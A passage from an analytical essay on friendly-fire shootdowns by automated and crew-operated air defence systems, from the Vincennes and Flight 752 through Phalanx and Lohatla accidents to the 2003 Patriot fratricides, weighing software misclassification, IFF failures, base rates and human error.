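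The large screens on which Rogers followed the battle could not display altitude. According to *Machine Failing*, Aegis also did not alert operators when it gave a track a new number. Richard Pew, a psychologist who testified to Congress for the American Psychological Association, said that designers decide what to automate before anyone has properly studied how operators will work with the result.

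In the official inquiry, Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens and making the IFF equipment follow the selected track automatically. Crowe asked for more work on the displays as a whole. Both still judged that Aegis had worked as designed, and they attributed the accident mainly to combat stress and Iran's conduct.

The design explains only part of the mistake. Crist pointed out that the officer advising Rogers on the air threat could have glanced at the console in front of him and seen that the report of a dive was wrong. He trusted the petty officers instead. A better display would have made the report easier to check, but someone would still have had to look at it.

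Fogarty found no negligence. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, Crist had censured one officer, but the defence secretary ordered him to withdraw the censure. Rogers received a medal at the end of his tour.

### Flight 752 over Tehran

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air defence crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American troops in Iraq a few hours earlier, in retaliation for the killing of General Qasem Soleimani. Iranian air defence crews were expecting a counter-attack, but the government had left the airspace open to airliners.

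The crew belonged to the Revolutionary Guards and operated a Tor-M1, a Russian-made short-range system that carries its radar and missiles on one vehicle. Iran's civil aviation authority said in its final report of March 2021 that the crew had moved the vehicle and failed to realign its radar with north, which left every bearing wrong by more than 100 degrees. Flight 752 took off at 06:12 local time, about an hour late. It was south-east of the battery and flying away from the airport, but according to the authority, the operator's screen showed it in the south-west, heading for the capital.

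The operator tried to report the track to his command centre, but the message did not get through. His orders forbade him to fire without permission if he lost contact. He fired anyway, about a minute after he had first seen the aircraft, and launched a second missile roughly half a minute later. The burning airliner crashed at about 06:18. For three days Iran denied shooting the aircraft down. When it admitted doing so, a Revolutionary Guards general said the operator had taken the airliner for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide.

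The operator might have had only ten seconds to respond to a real cruise missile, but he had no such deadline with an airliner. The misaligned radar explains only part of his mistake. It would have given him the wrong direction for the aircraft, but not the wrong speed or height, and a jet climbing slowly after take-off does not move like a cruise missile approaching a city. Carlson had used the same kind of evidence to judge that Flight 655 was not a threat.

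Many Canadian citizens and residents were aboard, and Canada's government appointed its own forensic team, which reported in June 2021. In line with Iran's account, the team found no evidence that Iranian officials had planned the shootdown, and it thought the operator had probably acted alone after misidentifying the aircraft. But it called the account misleading and superficial, saying Iran had not properly explained how the crew came to misalign the radar, why communications failed, or why the operator broke his orders. The team put much of the responsibility on senior officials, who had kept the airspace open to airliners while missile crews were on alert and had not warned the airlines.

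In May 2021 an Ontario judge ruled that the attack was probably intentional. Iran did not take part in the case, so the court heard only the families' side. The forensic team's finding is better evidence of what the operator intended, but Iran controlled the radar, the recordings and the witnesses, and nobody outside the country has been able to test its account fully.

### People fired at both aircraft

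Crews using systems built to stop machines killed 466 civilians in these two shootdowns because they mistook airliners for threats. A person made the final decision to fire each time, so a rule requiring human approval for every shot would not have prevented either shootdown. The Tehran operator ignored orders that already required his superiors' approval.

The machine-only rule would not have helped either. The Iranian operator thought he was firing at a missile and Rogers thought he was firing at a piloted fighter, and the rule as worded allows both. After the attack on the *Stark*, the Navy loosened its written orders before 1988 so that captains could fire sooner in self-defence, but it gave the computer no new authority.

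Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243 may belong with these cases, but its cause is less clear. On 25 December 2024 the aircraft was approaching Grozny, in southern Russia, while Russian air defences were firing at Ukrainian drones. It was badly damaged, crossed the Caspian Sea and crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people aboard. Three days later President Vladimir Putin apologised that the incident had happened in Russian airspace but did not say Russia had caused it. In October 2025 he admitted that two Russian missiles had exploded about ten metres from the aircraft, and he mentioned both the drones and technical faults in the air defence system. His statement did not make clear whether a crew mistook the airliner for a drone or missiles meant for a drone exploded near it. It also left open whether a person or a computer chose the target.

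## Close-in guns that hit people

In both airliner cases a person fired the missiles. Crews of close-in guns more often leave the firing to the computer, and these guns have hit friendly ships, an aircraft and soldiers. Three of the accidents, in 1989, 1991 and 1996, involved Phalanx. In the fourth, in 2007, a South African anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers. No one had set any of these guns to attack people, so the four accidents are not evidence of looser rules.

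### How Phalanx aims and fires

Phalanx carries its own search radar, tracking radar and computer on the same mount as a six-barrelled 20 mm gun, so it can work without the ship's other sensors. In automatic mode, the search radar scans the surroundings. If an object passes the computer's tests of speed and heading, the mount turns towards it, the tracking radar takes over, and the gun fires once the target is close enough. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile* put the gun's rate of fire in 1987 at 3,000 rounds a minute and its range against missiles at about a mile (1.6 km).

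The rounds need more than a second to cover that mile, and in that time a missile flying at 300 m/s moves more than 300 m. The gun has to aim ahead of the missile, at its predicted position, and a small error in the prediction means a miss. To correct errors, the tracking radar follows the outgoing rounds as well as the target, a method called closed-loop tracking. Suppose the rounds pass 3 m to the left of a missile that is 1,000 m away. The aim is off by 3/1,000 of a radian, or about 0.17 degrees, so the computer shifts it that far to the right and measures again. At 50 rounds a second, the gun fires 25 rounds during a correction that takes half a second. It keeps firing and correcting its aim until the radar shows that the target is destroyed or no longer a threat.

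Because the tests cover only motion, a friendly jet flying low and fast towards the ship can pass them. The computer also doesn't account for what lies behind the target, unless someone has programmed it not to fire in that direction.

Such a gun can therefore hit the wrong people in three ways. It can select the wrong object, it can fire at the right object while people are in the line of fire, or one of its parts or programs can fail. Each cause needs a different remedy, but people often confuse the causes in the first reports of an accident.

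### Two ships in the line of fire

In October 1989 the amphibious cargo ship USS *El Paso* fired its Phalanx in an exercise about 80 miles south-east of Norfolk, Virginia. Projectiles or shrapnel hit two sailors on another ship in the exercise, USS *Iwo Jima*, and killed one, the navigator, Lieutenant Commander Timothy Kirtley. In the usual retelling, the gun hit its target, a drone, and then fired at the falling wreckage, with the *Iwo Jima* beyond it. If that is accurate, the gun selected the right target and nothing in it broke. A radar that measures only motion may be unable to distinguish a live threat from debris still moving fast towards the ship.

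The second accident happened in combat, on 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War. The battleship USS *Missouri* was shelling an Iraqi-held island off Kuwait and launched chaff, clouds of metal-coated fibres that draw radar-guided missiles away from a ship. The frigate USS *Jarrett*, two to three miles away, had its Phalanx in automatic mode, and the gun fired a short burst at the chaff. According to GulfLINK's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, a Pentagon account, a former officer of the *Missouri* estimated that four rounds hit the battleship. Most bounced off and nobody was hurt, but one went through a thin bulkhead and a guest cabin.

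The Pentagon account places the burst in an engagement in which a British destroyer, HMS *Gloucester*, shot down a real Iraqi missile. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places it later that afternoon, after the *Gloucester* had left. In that version, another British ship saw smoke from a burning oil well and warned that a missile was probably on its way. The *Missouri* launched chaff in response to this human false alarm, and the *Jarrett*'s gun mistook the chaff for a threat and fired at it. The War Zone's version is probably the better one because it is more detailed and explains why different ships were present.

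GulfLINK calls the burst a malfunction but does not identify a fault. Something may well have gone wrong, because drifting chaff should be too slow to pass the speed test. The crew may have set the limits too wide, or the radar may have mismeasured the speed of a spreading cloud. Even so, the gun had no other way to tell chaff from a missile, so the accident is better classed as a wrong target, made worse by a friendly ship in the line of fire.

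The *Missouri* was two to three miles away, while Phalanx is meant to stop a missile at one mile. At that distance the rounds had lost most of their energy, but they were still dangerous to anyone standing in the open.

### The aircraft that was towing the target

On 4 June 1996 an American A-6 Intruder, a two-seat attack aircraft, was towing a target past the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri* during an exercise west of Hawaii. One of the destroyer's Phalanx guns shot down the aircraft instead of the target. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* recounts that both men ejected and a boat from the *Yugiri* picked them up within minutes. The pilot needed surgery for cuts to his face.

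Officials first suspected a fault in the gun, which Japanese defence officials said was supposed to be programmed so that it could not shoot the aircraft, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996). Four months later, the Japanese inquiry blamed human error. The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996) reports that the inquiry found the gunnery officer had ordered the gun to fire before anyone had contacted the aircraft to confirm its position, and faulted the captain for failing to notice.

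The distances show how much depended on that order. American officials said the target was about 2.5 miles behind the aircraft, which was flying at 340 knots, or 175 m/s. Suppose the aircraft flew straight over the ship and the gun could reach one mile in any direction. When the aircraft was a mile past the ship and out of reach, the target would still have been 1.5 miles short of the ship, half a mile outside the gun's reach. It would have covered that half mile in less than five seconds. The crew could safely have switched the gun on during those seconds, but not earlier, when the aircraft was the only object within reach.

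A Japanese official said the cable was 100 m long. If so, the aircraft and the target would have been within the gun's reach together for almost the whole pass, with no safe moment. The crew would have had to rely on the gun following the right one of two echoes. A speed limit could not have helped with either cable, since an aircraft and the target it tows fly at the same speed.

It is unclear whether the gun then selected the aircraft by itself or an operator had pointed it there. Either way, "human error" fairly describes the early order. But the order led to a shootdown because the gun could not recognise an aircraft with two people in it, and the crew's timing was the main protection against the gun firing on one.

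### Lohatla

The worst accident also has the most disputed cause. On 12 October 2007, soldiers at the South African Army's training centre at Lohatla, in the Northern Cape, were using live ammunition for the first time in their exercise. The Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) reports that eight guns stood 20 m apart in a line facing north. Each was an Oerlikon with twin 35 mm barrels that fire explosive shells. One gun swung about 90 degrees to the left, which would have pointed it along the line, and fired. It killed nine soldiers and injured 15 others.

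The day after the accident, *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007) described a gun swinging wildly and firing hundreds of shells until its two 250-round magazines were empty, while an officer tried to stop it. A few days later, however, the defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, told parliament that the burst had lasted an eighth of a second, according to the Mail & Guardian. A later report gave eight shells in two seconds. These figures conflict, but both describe a short burst. A few explosive shells could have done this much harm among crews standing so close together.

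People soon suspected the gun's computer. MountainRunner's blog post *Robot kills 9, injuries 14* relayed press reports that raised the possibility of a software fault. One person quoted in them suspected that the defence force had taken shortcuts in testing upgrades because funding came only a year at a time. The post also quoted an official who assumed that the problem was mechanical.

In January 2008 an army board of inquiry found that the cause was mechanical, a broken connection between the gearbox that turns the gun and the lever that selects hand drive (Semono 2008, *Lekota*). Inspectors found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, and Lekota said the manufacturer had not told South Africa. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht 2008) reports that the police likewise ruled out software and negligence.

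Richard Young, who ran a defence technology company, objected to the finding on negligence. He told Engelbrecht that the gun seemed to have been missing its end-stops, which keep it from turning outside a set arc and cut the power if it starts to. His objection does not contradict the mechanical explanation, because end-stops would have limited the damage whatever had made the gun turn.

The board was investigating its own army, and blaming a manufacturer suited the defence ministry. But independent engineers and scientists led its technical committee, and the ten damaged guns are physical evidence. The software theory rests mostly on speculation from the first days, so a mechanical failure is the more likely cause. Even a software fault would not make Lohatla a case of a weapon choosing human targets, because none of these accounts includes evidence that the gun had detected the soldiers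 and selected them. It belongs with industrial accidents in which machinery breaks while people are standing too near.

### The gun that never fired

Leaving a defensive gun switched off can also lead to deaths. On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi jet mistakenly attacked the frigate USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf with two Exocet missiles. The ship's Phalanx did not fire, both missiles hit, and 37 sailors died. The attack later influenced the captain of the *Vincennes*.

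Captain Glenn Brindel told reporters three days later that his crew had been switching the gun from manual to automatic when the first missile struck. In the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, he said he normally kept it out of automatic because it might shoot at harmless aircraft flying low. Industry sources replied in the same newspaper that a crew could set the gun to look only for objects moving at rocket speed. That would have protected many slower aircraft, but the A-6 and chaff incidents later showed that such settings do not prevent every mistake.

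The official inquiry contradicted Brindel. In the report, which the U.S. Navy (2018) released with many passages blacked out, Rear Admiral Grant Sharp found that the gun had been on stand-by throughout the attack. Its operator had gone to the toilet about 20 minutes earlier without telling the officer in charge, and nobody had taken his place. Nobody was manning the weapons control officer's post either. When an ensign went to fill it in the last two minutes, he had to ask the ship's second-in-command to get out of the chair.

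The written rules did not require any of this. The *Stark*'s orders stated that the Navy did not intend "to absorb a first attack". But Iraq was nearly an ally, and its jets flew over American ships every day. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* counts 330 Iraqi anti-shipping missions in the previous nine months. At 21:03 a radar operator asked permission to warn the pilot, and the officer in charge told him to wait. The aircraft fired its first missile at 21:07, and it hit the ship at 21:09.

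The automatic mode might have saved the ship. The U.S. Naval Institute thinks the gun could have stopped both missiles if the crew had used that mode and turned the ship side-on to the attack. Instead, the *Stark* held its course, and the missiles came in near the edge of the gun's blind zone. The gun also may not have been working properly. Its crew had not fired it since 22 March, although they were supposed to test-fire it every month, and a badly connected wire had made it fail some of its checks.

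It is unclear how many people would have been saved by stopping only one missile. The U.S. Naval Institute attributes the casualties to the second missile, whose warhead exploded. According to Sharp's report, the first did more damage even though its warhead failed to explode, because it carried burning propellant deeper into the ship.

The attack on the *Stark* is strong evidence for keeping a gun ready, but weaker evidence for letting it fire on its own. Phalanx also has a manual mode, in which it searches for targets but waits for an operator to fire, and the crew did not use that either. Three days earlier, when an Iraqi jet approached the destroyer USS *Coontz*, its crew had themselves decided to turn the ship side-on, ready a missile and arm the chaff launchers. The pilot never turned towards the ship.

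A manual mode would still have left the *Stark*'s crew very little time. The ship's other sensors gave no warning of the missiles, and the lookout who saw the first launch at first took it for a ship. Phalanx's own alarm might have been the crew's first clear warning, perhaps only seconds before the missile arrived. Automatic mode is meant for a crew that, like this one, has missed every earlier sign.

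Comparing the one death in Phalanx's three accidents with the 37 on the *Stark* unfairly favours automatic mode, because captains such as Brindel kept the gun out of automatic when friendly aircraft were about. If they had left it on all the time, there would probably have been more accidents, but nobody knows how many.

### Later safeguards

Navies and armies have since added safeguards, mostly to avoid hitting people near or behind the target. One is a no-fire sector, a range of directions in which the gun will not shoot. The 270 m *Missouri*, seen side-on from 4 km, would have filled about four degrees of the *Jarrett*'s horizon, so a fairly narrow sector would have covered it. But a ship of that length moving across the view at 15 m/s leaves such a sector in 18 seconds, so the crew must keep updating the sector or make it much wider. The gun also will not fire at a missile that comes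 from behind the friendly ship.

On land, rounds that miss will come down where people may be. The shipborne Phalanx fires solid metal rounds, but the land-based Centurion uses explosive ones that destroy themselves after about 2 km, when the tracer in the base burns out. Rounds like these would have blown up before they reached the *Missouri*. They do not protect people within about 2 km of the gun, or the crew of an aircraft that the gun misidentifies as a rocket.

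Cameras do more to solve the problem of identifying targets. The War Zone reports that since 1996 Phalanx has gained infrared and ordinary cameras that point where the gun points, so an operator can see what the gun is about to hit. They could have saved the A-6 if someone had been watching the screen and had time to stop the gun. The cameras also made Phalanx more useful against boats.

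## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot crews usually fire at targets too far away to see, so they can't check them with a camera as a modern Phalanx crew can. They know a target only as a symbol and some numbers on a screen. In March and April 2003, during the US-led invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries mistook a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 for missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 fired at a Patriot radar. Armed forces call attacks on their own side or its allies fratricide.

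The batteries were there to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, they had no assigned role against aircraft, though they could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions. The batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. According to *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a television report by a journalist embedded with a Patriot battalion, the first interception, on 20 March, protected a site with 4,000 soldiers and 100 helicopters.

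### The Tornado

At 02:48 local time on 23 March, two Tornados were returning from Iraq to the Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The second had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet (5,500 m) when a Patriot missile hit it. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry's findings.

The battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared indicating an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Patriot's computer identifies such missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria were very broad because they had to cover the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, and a jet descending towards the battery met them. The British board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based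 on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The crew had about a minute to decide. They sent the IFF question, got no answer and fired. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The Tornado did not respond to IFF interrogation because its IFF had a fault. Ground staff had tested the encrypted mode, Mode 4, before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches at the right times, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had responded to any interrogation during the mission. The most likely cause was a kind of power failure that might not trigger a cockpit warning. Riggs recalls that other Patriot soldiers first heard that the two dead men were to blame, and press reports said the crew had failed to switch the IFF on. The board rejected the idea that the navigator had turned it off, by accident or on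 purpose.

Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted mode, Mode 1, but the battery did not have the codes for it. The board counted the missing codes among the causes. Having them would have made a difference only if Mode 1 was still working on the Tornado, and a power failure could have disabled both modes.

The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The crew could not see the wider air picture, which would have made a returning jet easier to recognise. The poor connection may also explain the missing Mode 1 codes.

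The Tornado's crew had followed the published speeds and heights for returning to base. Those procedures did not allow for where the Patriot batteries stood or which way they could fire. Aircraft whose IFF had failed had a separate procedure, but a crew could use it only if they knew about the failure.

US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the battery had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within its rules of engagement. It found no negligence, as the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports. The British board agreed that the crew had obeyed the rules but listed those rules as a cause because they had not stopped the crew from firing at a friendly aircraft in self-defence.

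It is less clear whether the crew or the system released the missile. The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew launched it, while the Defense Science Board describes Patriot's operation during the war as "largely automatic". The crew may therefore have had a minute to decide whether to fire, or only a minute to stop the system from firing.

### The F-16 and the Patriot radar

The next day, an American pilot hit a Patriot battery with a real anti-radiation missile. The pilot was flying an F-16 south of Najaf, in southern Iraq, when a ground radar locked on to the aircraft. The pilot mistook the radar for part of an Iraqi missile system, fired at it and damaged it. Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* and Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003) date this to Monday, 24 March, but *Machine Failing* puts it a day later. An official told Dawn's news agency that nobody was hurt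 because the radar stood some distance from the rest of the battery.

The pilot had reason to be nervous, because a Patriot had killed the Tornado's crew the day before. Patriot radars also often locked on to friendly aircraft, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, a retelling of a history of the air war. It is unclear how the battery had classified the F-16 or whether it was close to firing.

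StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) adds that the battery's crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. That would have turned an operator-supervised weapon into an unsupervised one without any decision by headquarters. But StrategyPage names no source, so the claim is weak evidence. A person certainly chose the target, and the Patriot did not fire. The case shows how badly the two services were coordinating, but we can learn little from it about autonomous targeting.

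### Missiles that did not exist

Patriot crews had been seeing false missiles since before the invasion. In February 2003, Riggs was in a battalion command post in Kuwait when the symbol of an incoming ballistic missile appeared. An employee of Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, burst in and shouted at the soldiers not to shoot. They told Riggs afterwards that they had nearly brought down a Navy F-18.

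Sometimes the computer labelled a real aircraft as a missile. More often it showed a missile where there was nothing, and Riggs puts these false tracks in the hundreds. A battery in Jordan had run into the same problem earlier, but according to an internal Army report, the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait never heard about it. Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce the false tracks, so crews could not practise telling them from real ones.

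The physicist Theodore Postol proposes in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* that the batteries were interfering with one another. A radar measures distance by timing an echo. If the echo returns after a time *t*, the object is at a distance of *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light, because the pulse has travelled out and back. This works only if the echo comes from the radar's own pulse.

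Suppose radars A and B are following the same aircraft, at distances *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub>, and A sends its pulse a short time Δ*t* after B. Part of A's pulse bounces off the aircraft and reaches B. If B's computer treats it as an echo of B's own pulse, it calculates

apparent distance = *R*<sub>B</sub> + (*c*Δ*t* + *R*<sub>A</sub> − *R*<sub>B</sub>)/2.

Everything after *R*<sub>B</sub> is error. To use invented figures, suppose A sends its pulse 100 microseconds after B (30 km at the speed of light) and is 10 km farther from the aircraft than B is. B then shows a second object, called a ghost track, 20 km beyond the real one.

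The ghost can also move faster than the aircraft. If the delay between the pulses shrinks by 5 microseconds every second, the ghost gets an extra 750 m closer each second. If the aircraft is approaching at 250 m/s, B's screen shows something arriving at 1,000 m/s, about three times the speed of sound, which is the top speed Riggs gives for Iraqi missiles.

Postol calls his explanation a guess, but it has support. Hawley, the Army psychologist, also attributes the false track of 2 April to electromagnetic interference. In MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), the defence analyst John Pike says the Army had never planned to operate so many batteries so close together. The theory is hard to test because, according to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders was working on the night of the second shootdown.

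### The F/A-18

Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White and another F/A-18 pilot were flying back to the carrier USS *Kitty Hawk* from a mission near Karbala, about 50 miles from Baghdad. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's findings. One Patriot battery reported White's jet as an Iraqi missile to the battalion's command centre, which also labelled the track a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, also detected the jet and concluded that a missile was heading for it and the troops it was protecting.

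Riggs had left the battalion by then, but his sources described the second battery's screen. It showed the symbol for a ballistic missile, with a launch point in Iraq and an impact point at the battery's position. Several batteries appeared to be tracking the same object, and it did not look like any false track the crew had seen. Intelligence officers had predicted heavy attacks with chemical warheads in that area.

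Central Command found that the matching reports had made everyone "increasingly confident" that the missile was real. That reasoning would have been sound if the reports had been independent. If each battery showed a false missile on one night in 100, to use an invented figure, two independent batteries would both show one on the same night only once in 10,000 nights. But if interference between their radars causes the false tracks, a false track on one screen makes one on the other much more likely, and the second report adds little evidence.

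The launch came about through a safeguard. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look at each target before a battery fired, so they put the launchers on standby but left the batteries in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. According to Hawley, the tactical director, the officer in charge of the battalion's fire, then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant the crews to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, which he either didn't know or had forgotten, so the first launcher to become ready fired at the false track.

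An operator could have opened a display that showed whether the target was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. According to Riggs, two interceptors had launched before anyone could check that display.

The Washington Post writes that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which suggests a deliberate decision to fire. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes Central Command as saying that the centre ordered the battery "to launch status" and that soldiers violated the procedures for obtaining that status. Central Command's version fits Hawley's account better. Everyone involved believed the missile was real and might well have fired at it a few seconds later, but the order that released the interceptors was probably not meant to launch them.

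Hawley doubts that the crew ever knew they had engaged an aircraft. The interceptors were PAC-3s, a new type that destroys its target by hitting it directly. He thinks the interceptors' own radars searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist and found White's jet. A ghost track appears in the same direction as the aircraft that produces it, which may explain why the jet was where they searched. Postol told MIT Technology Review that the interceptors finding the jet points to another fault. They should have searched only a small area, but he says they changed course considerably to reach an aircraft on a very different path from the target's.

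White saw two flashes through his night-vision equipment and tried to evade the missiles, which hit his aircraft in less than ten seconds. An Army board later recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director because he had not called off the interceptors in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight, and the timing supports his view. In less than ten seconds, the director would have had to realise that the order had caused a launch, that the track was false and that an aircraft was in the way. Central Command announced that it would discipline no one.

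The other F/A-18 was nearly shot down too. Riggs reports that officers at another Patriot battery, about 100 miles to the south, saw its symbol change from "unknown" to a ballistic missile and received orders to launch. They had more time because they were farther from the front, so they waited and looked more closely at the flight data. The next day, the battery that had killed White showed 15 ballistic missiles on its screen at once. Its officers had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to fire, but they didn't because they no longer trusted the system.

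### Two engagements in eleven

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts eleven engagements by American Patriot units during the invasion. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18% were fratricides. *Machine Failing* gives 25%, or three in twelve, because it includes the F-16's attack on the radar. The Patriot did not engage anything in that case, so 18% is the better figure. It is still rough, because even if each engagement were an independent trial, two in eleven would be compatible with a long-run share anywhere between about 2% and 52%.

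As with the criteria for labelling silent aircraft hostile, the share of targets that are mistakes, here 18%, depends partly on how rare the enemy is. In an invented case, 10,000 friendly flights pass a system that mistakes one in 5,000 of them for a missile, which gives two false targets. If the system also detects nine real missiles, two of its eleven targets, or 18%, are friendly aircraft, even though it judged 99.98% of the friendly flights correctly.

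In general, if *F* is the number of friendly flights, *e* the share misclassified, and *M* the number of real missiles detected, then

false share of targets = *Fe* / (*Fe* + *M*).

In the table, the first three rows use the invented error rate, and the last uses the war's actual sorties and shootdowns.

| Friendly flights | Flights taken for missiles | False targets | Real missiles | False share |
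|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 2 | 9 | 18% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 2 | 200 | 1% |
| 41,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 8.2 | 9 | 48% |
| 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 9 | 18% |

The Defense Science Board made much the same point with the war's actual numbers. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles at defended areas. The Board described this as a 4,000-to-1 ratio of friends to enemies, though it is closer to 4,600 to 1. The Board thought automatic operation would suit heavy missile attacks, as in the second row of the table, but was poorly suited to this war. To keep friendly aircraft to 1% of its engagements with this traffic, a Patriot force could engage no more than about one in 450,000 friendly flights.

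The number of sorties is an imperfect measure of the risk, because many batteries could detect the same flight. The Board estimated that the roughly 60 batteries in the region could have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft, so even very rare failures could lead to a shootdown.

The software was wrong more often than the two shootdowns show, because crews and contractors stopped other mistakes before anyone fired. If Riggs is right that there were hundreds of false tracks, they far outnumbered the real missiles. With 200 false tracks and nine real missiles, about 96% of the missile symbols would have been wrong. The 18% is what remained after people had screened out most of the errors. Human supervision therefore caught many errors in 2003, even though it failed twice.

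Base rates also suggest a remedy, which is to use what is already known about the enemy. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, Postol argues that there was never a reason to fire at an aeroplane, because Iraq's air force was grounded. A rule against firing at aeroplanes would not by itself have saved either aircraft, since the computer had labelled both as missiles. Narrower criteria for what counts as a missile, such as the British board wanted, would have been more useful. But they would also make the system more likely to miss a real missile, and one with a chemical warhead could have killed far more than the three people who died in the shootdowns.

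### Weighing the causes

The classification software is the strongest candidate for a common cause. Both crews fired at a track that the computer had wrongly labelled, and the Army had seen the problem before. Hawley found that a series of operational tests had revealed such misclassifications, but the developers had not fully fixed them and nobody had told the crews. Patriots had also targeted friendly aircraft in exercises in March 2000 and April 2002, according to the Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. But the two errors differed. The Tornado was a real object that met overly broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles. The F/A-18 was probably shot down because of a track with no missile behind it, so narrower criteria would not have saved White.

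IFF failed too. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it after similar failures in many exercises. The British board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the Tornado engagement. The failure matters less for the F/A-18, because if the target was a ghost, it had no transponder, and any reply from White's jet would have come from a different distance.

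The case for better network links is mixed. The Defense Science Board wrote that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone", cut off from sources such as the radar planes that track friendly aircraft, which describes the Tornado's case well. On 2 April, however, the batteries and the command centre were in contact, and the connection spread the error and made people more certain of it. A link helps only if it brings in information from a different source, such as a flight plan or a radar plane, because data from another Patriot may repeat the mistake.

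The rules were permissive. Riggs reports that the batteries were on "weapons free", which he takes to mean that a battalion could launch without higher approval. In American doctrine the phrase concerns how sure a crew must be of a target's identity, so he may have been describing a delegation of authority. The "weapons free" status hardly mattered in the Tornado shootdown, because the battery fired in self-defence. The British board criticised the rules as too weak, but did not complain that anyone had recently relaxed them. Commanders had added a restriction before the F/A-18 incident, and its interaction with automatic mode helped to cause the launch.

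Crew error explains less of what happened. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado followed its rules and its training, which taught it to react quickly and trust the system. In the F/A-18 shootdown, soldiers did break the launch procedures, and the tactical director misjudged what the order would do. A crew could catch the mistake by checking the flight data, as the crew of the battery to the south did, but that crew had more time and no missile appeared to be heading for it.

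In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the cause lies much earlier, in a disconnect between the Army and its contractors during the development of Patriot's software, which he traces back at least to a modernisation contract that Raytheon won in 1985. They used a "waterfall" model, in which the Army fixes the requirements at the start and, as with Aegis, operators try the software only when it is too late to change the basic design. Engineers met their technical targets and left operators to deal with whatever the software could not handle, including cases where it confused friends with enemies.

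Ding tests this against two rival theories. According to the first, normal accident theory, failures are unavoidable in complex systems with little slack, because their parts interact in ways nobody foresees. He accepts that this fits the ghost tracks, which designers would have struggled to predict. But it fits the Tornado shootdown badly, because testers had already found that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile. According to the second, well-run organisations with experienced staff can operate dangerous technology safely. Ding replies that even expert crews would have had too little time and information to overrule the computer.

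Ding's argument explains why a known fault was still there in 2003, but not the power failure on the Tornado, the missing radio equipment or the return route planned without regard to the Patriot batteries. Software developers had no part in those. The Army could also have warned its crews about misclassification without rewriting any code. In his 2007 account, Hawley spreads the blame more widely than Ding does. He writes that after Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army units that used it went along with the developers' lack of urgency about classification errors. The soldiers' experience did reach the people in charge, but they did too little in response.

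The Tornado shootdown was more clearly avoidable. Narrower criteria, a working IFF, a better route or a slightly longer wait would probably each have prevented it. In the F/A-18 case, the false track made a shot likely, and the launcher order removed the last few seconds in which someone might have checked the target's speed. Both shootdowns belong with the cases in which people die by mistake, because both Patriot crews believed they were shooting at missiles.

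### What changed

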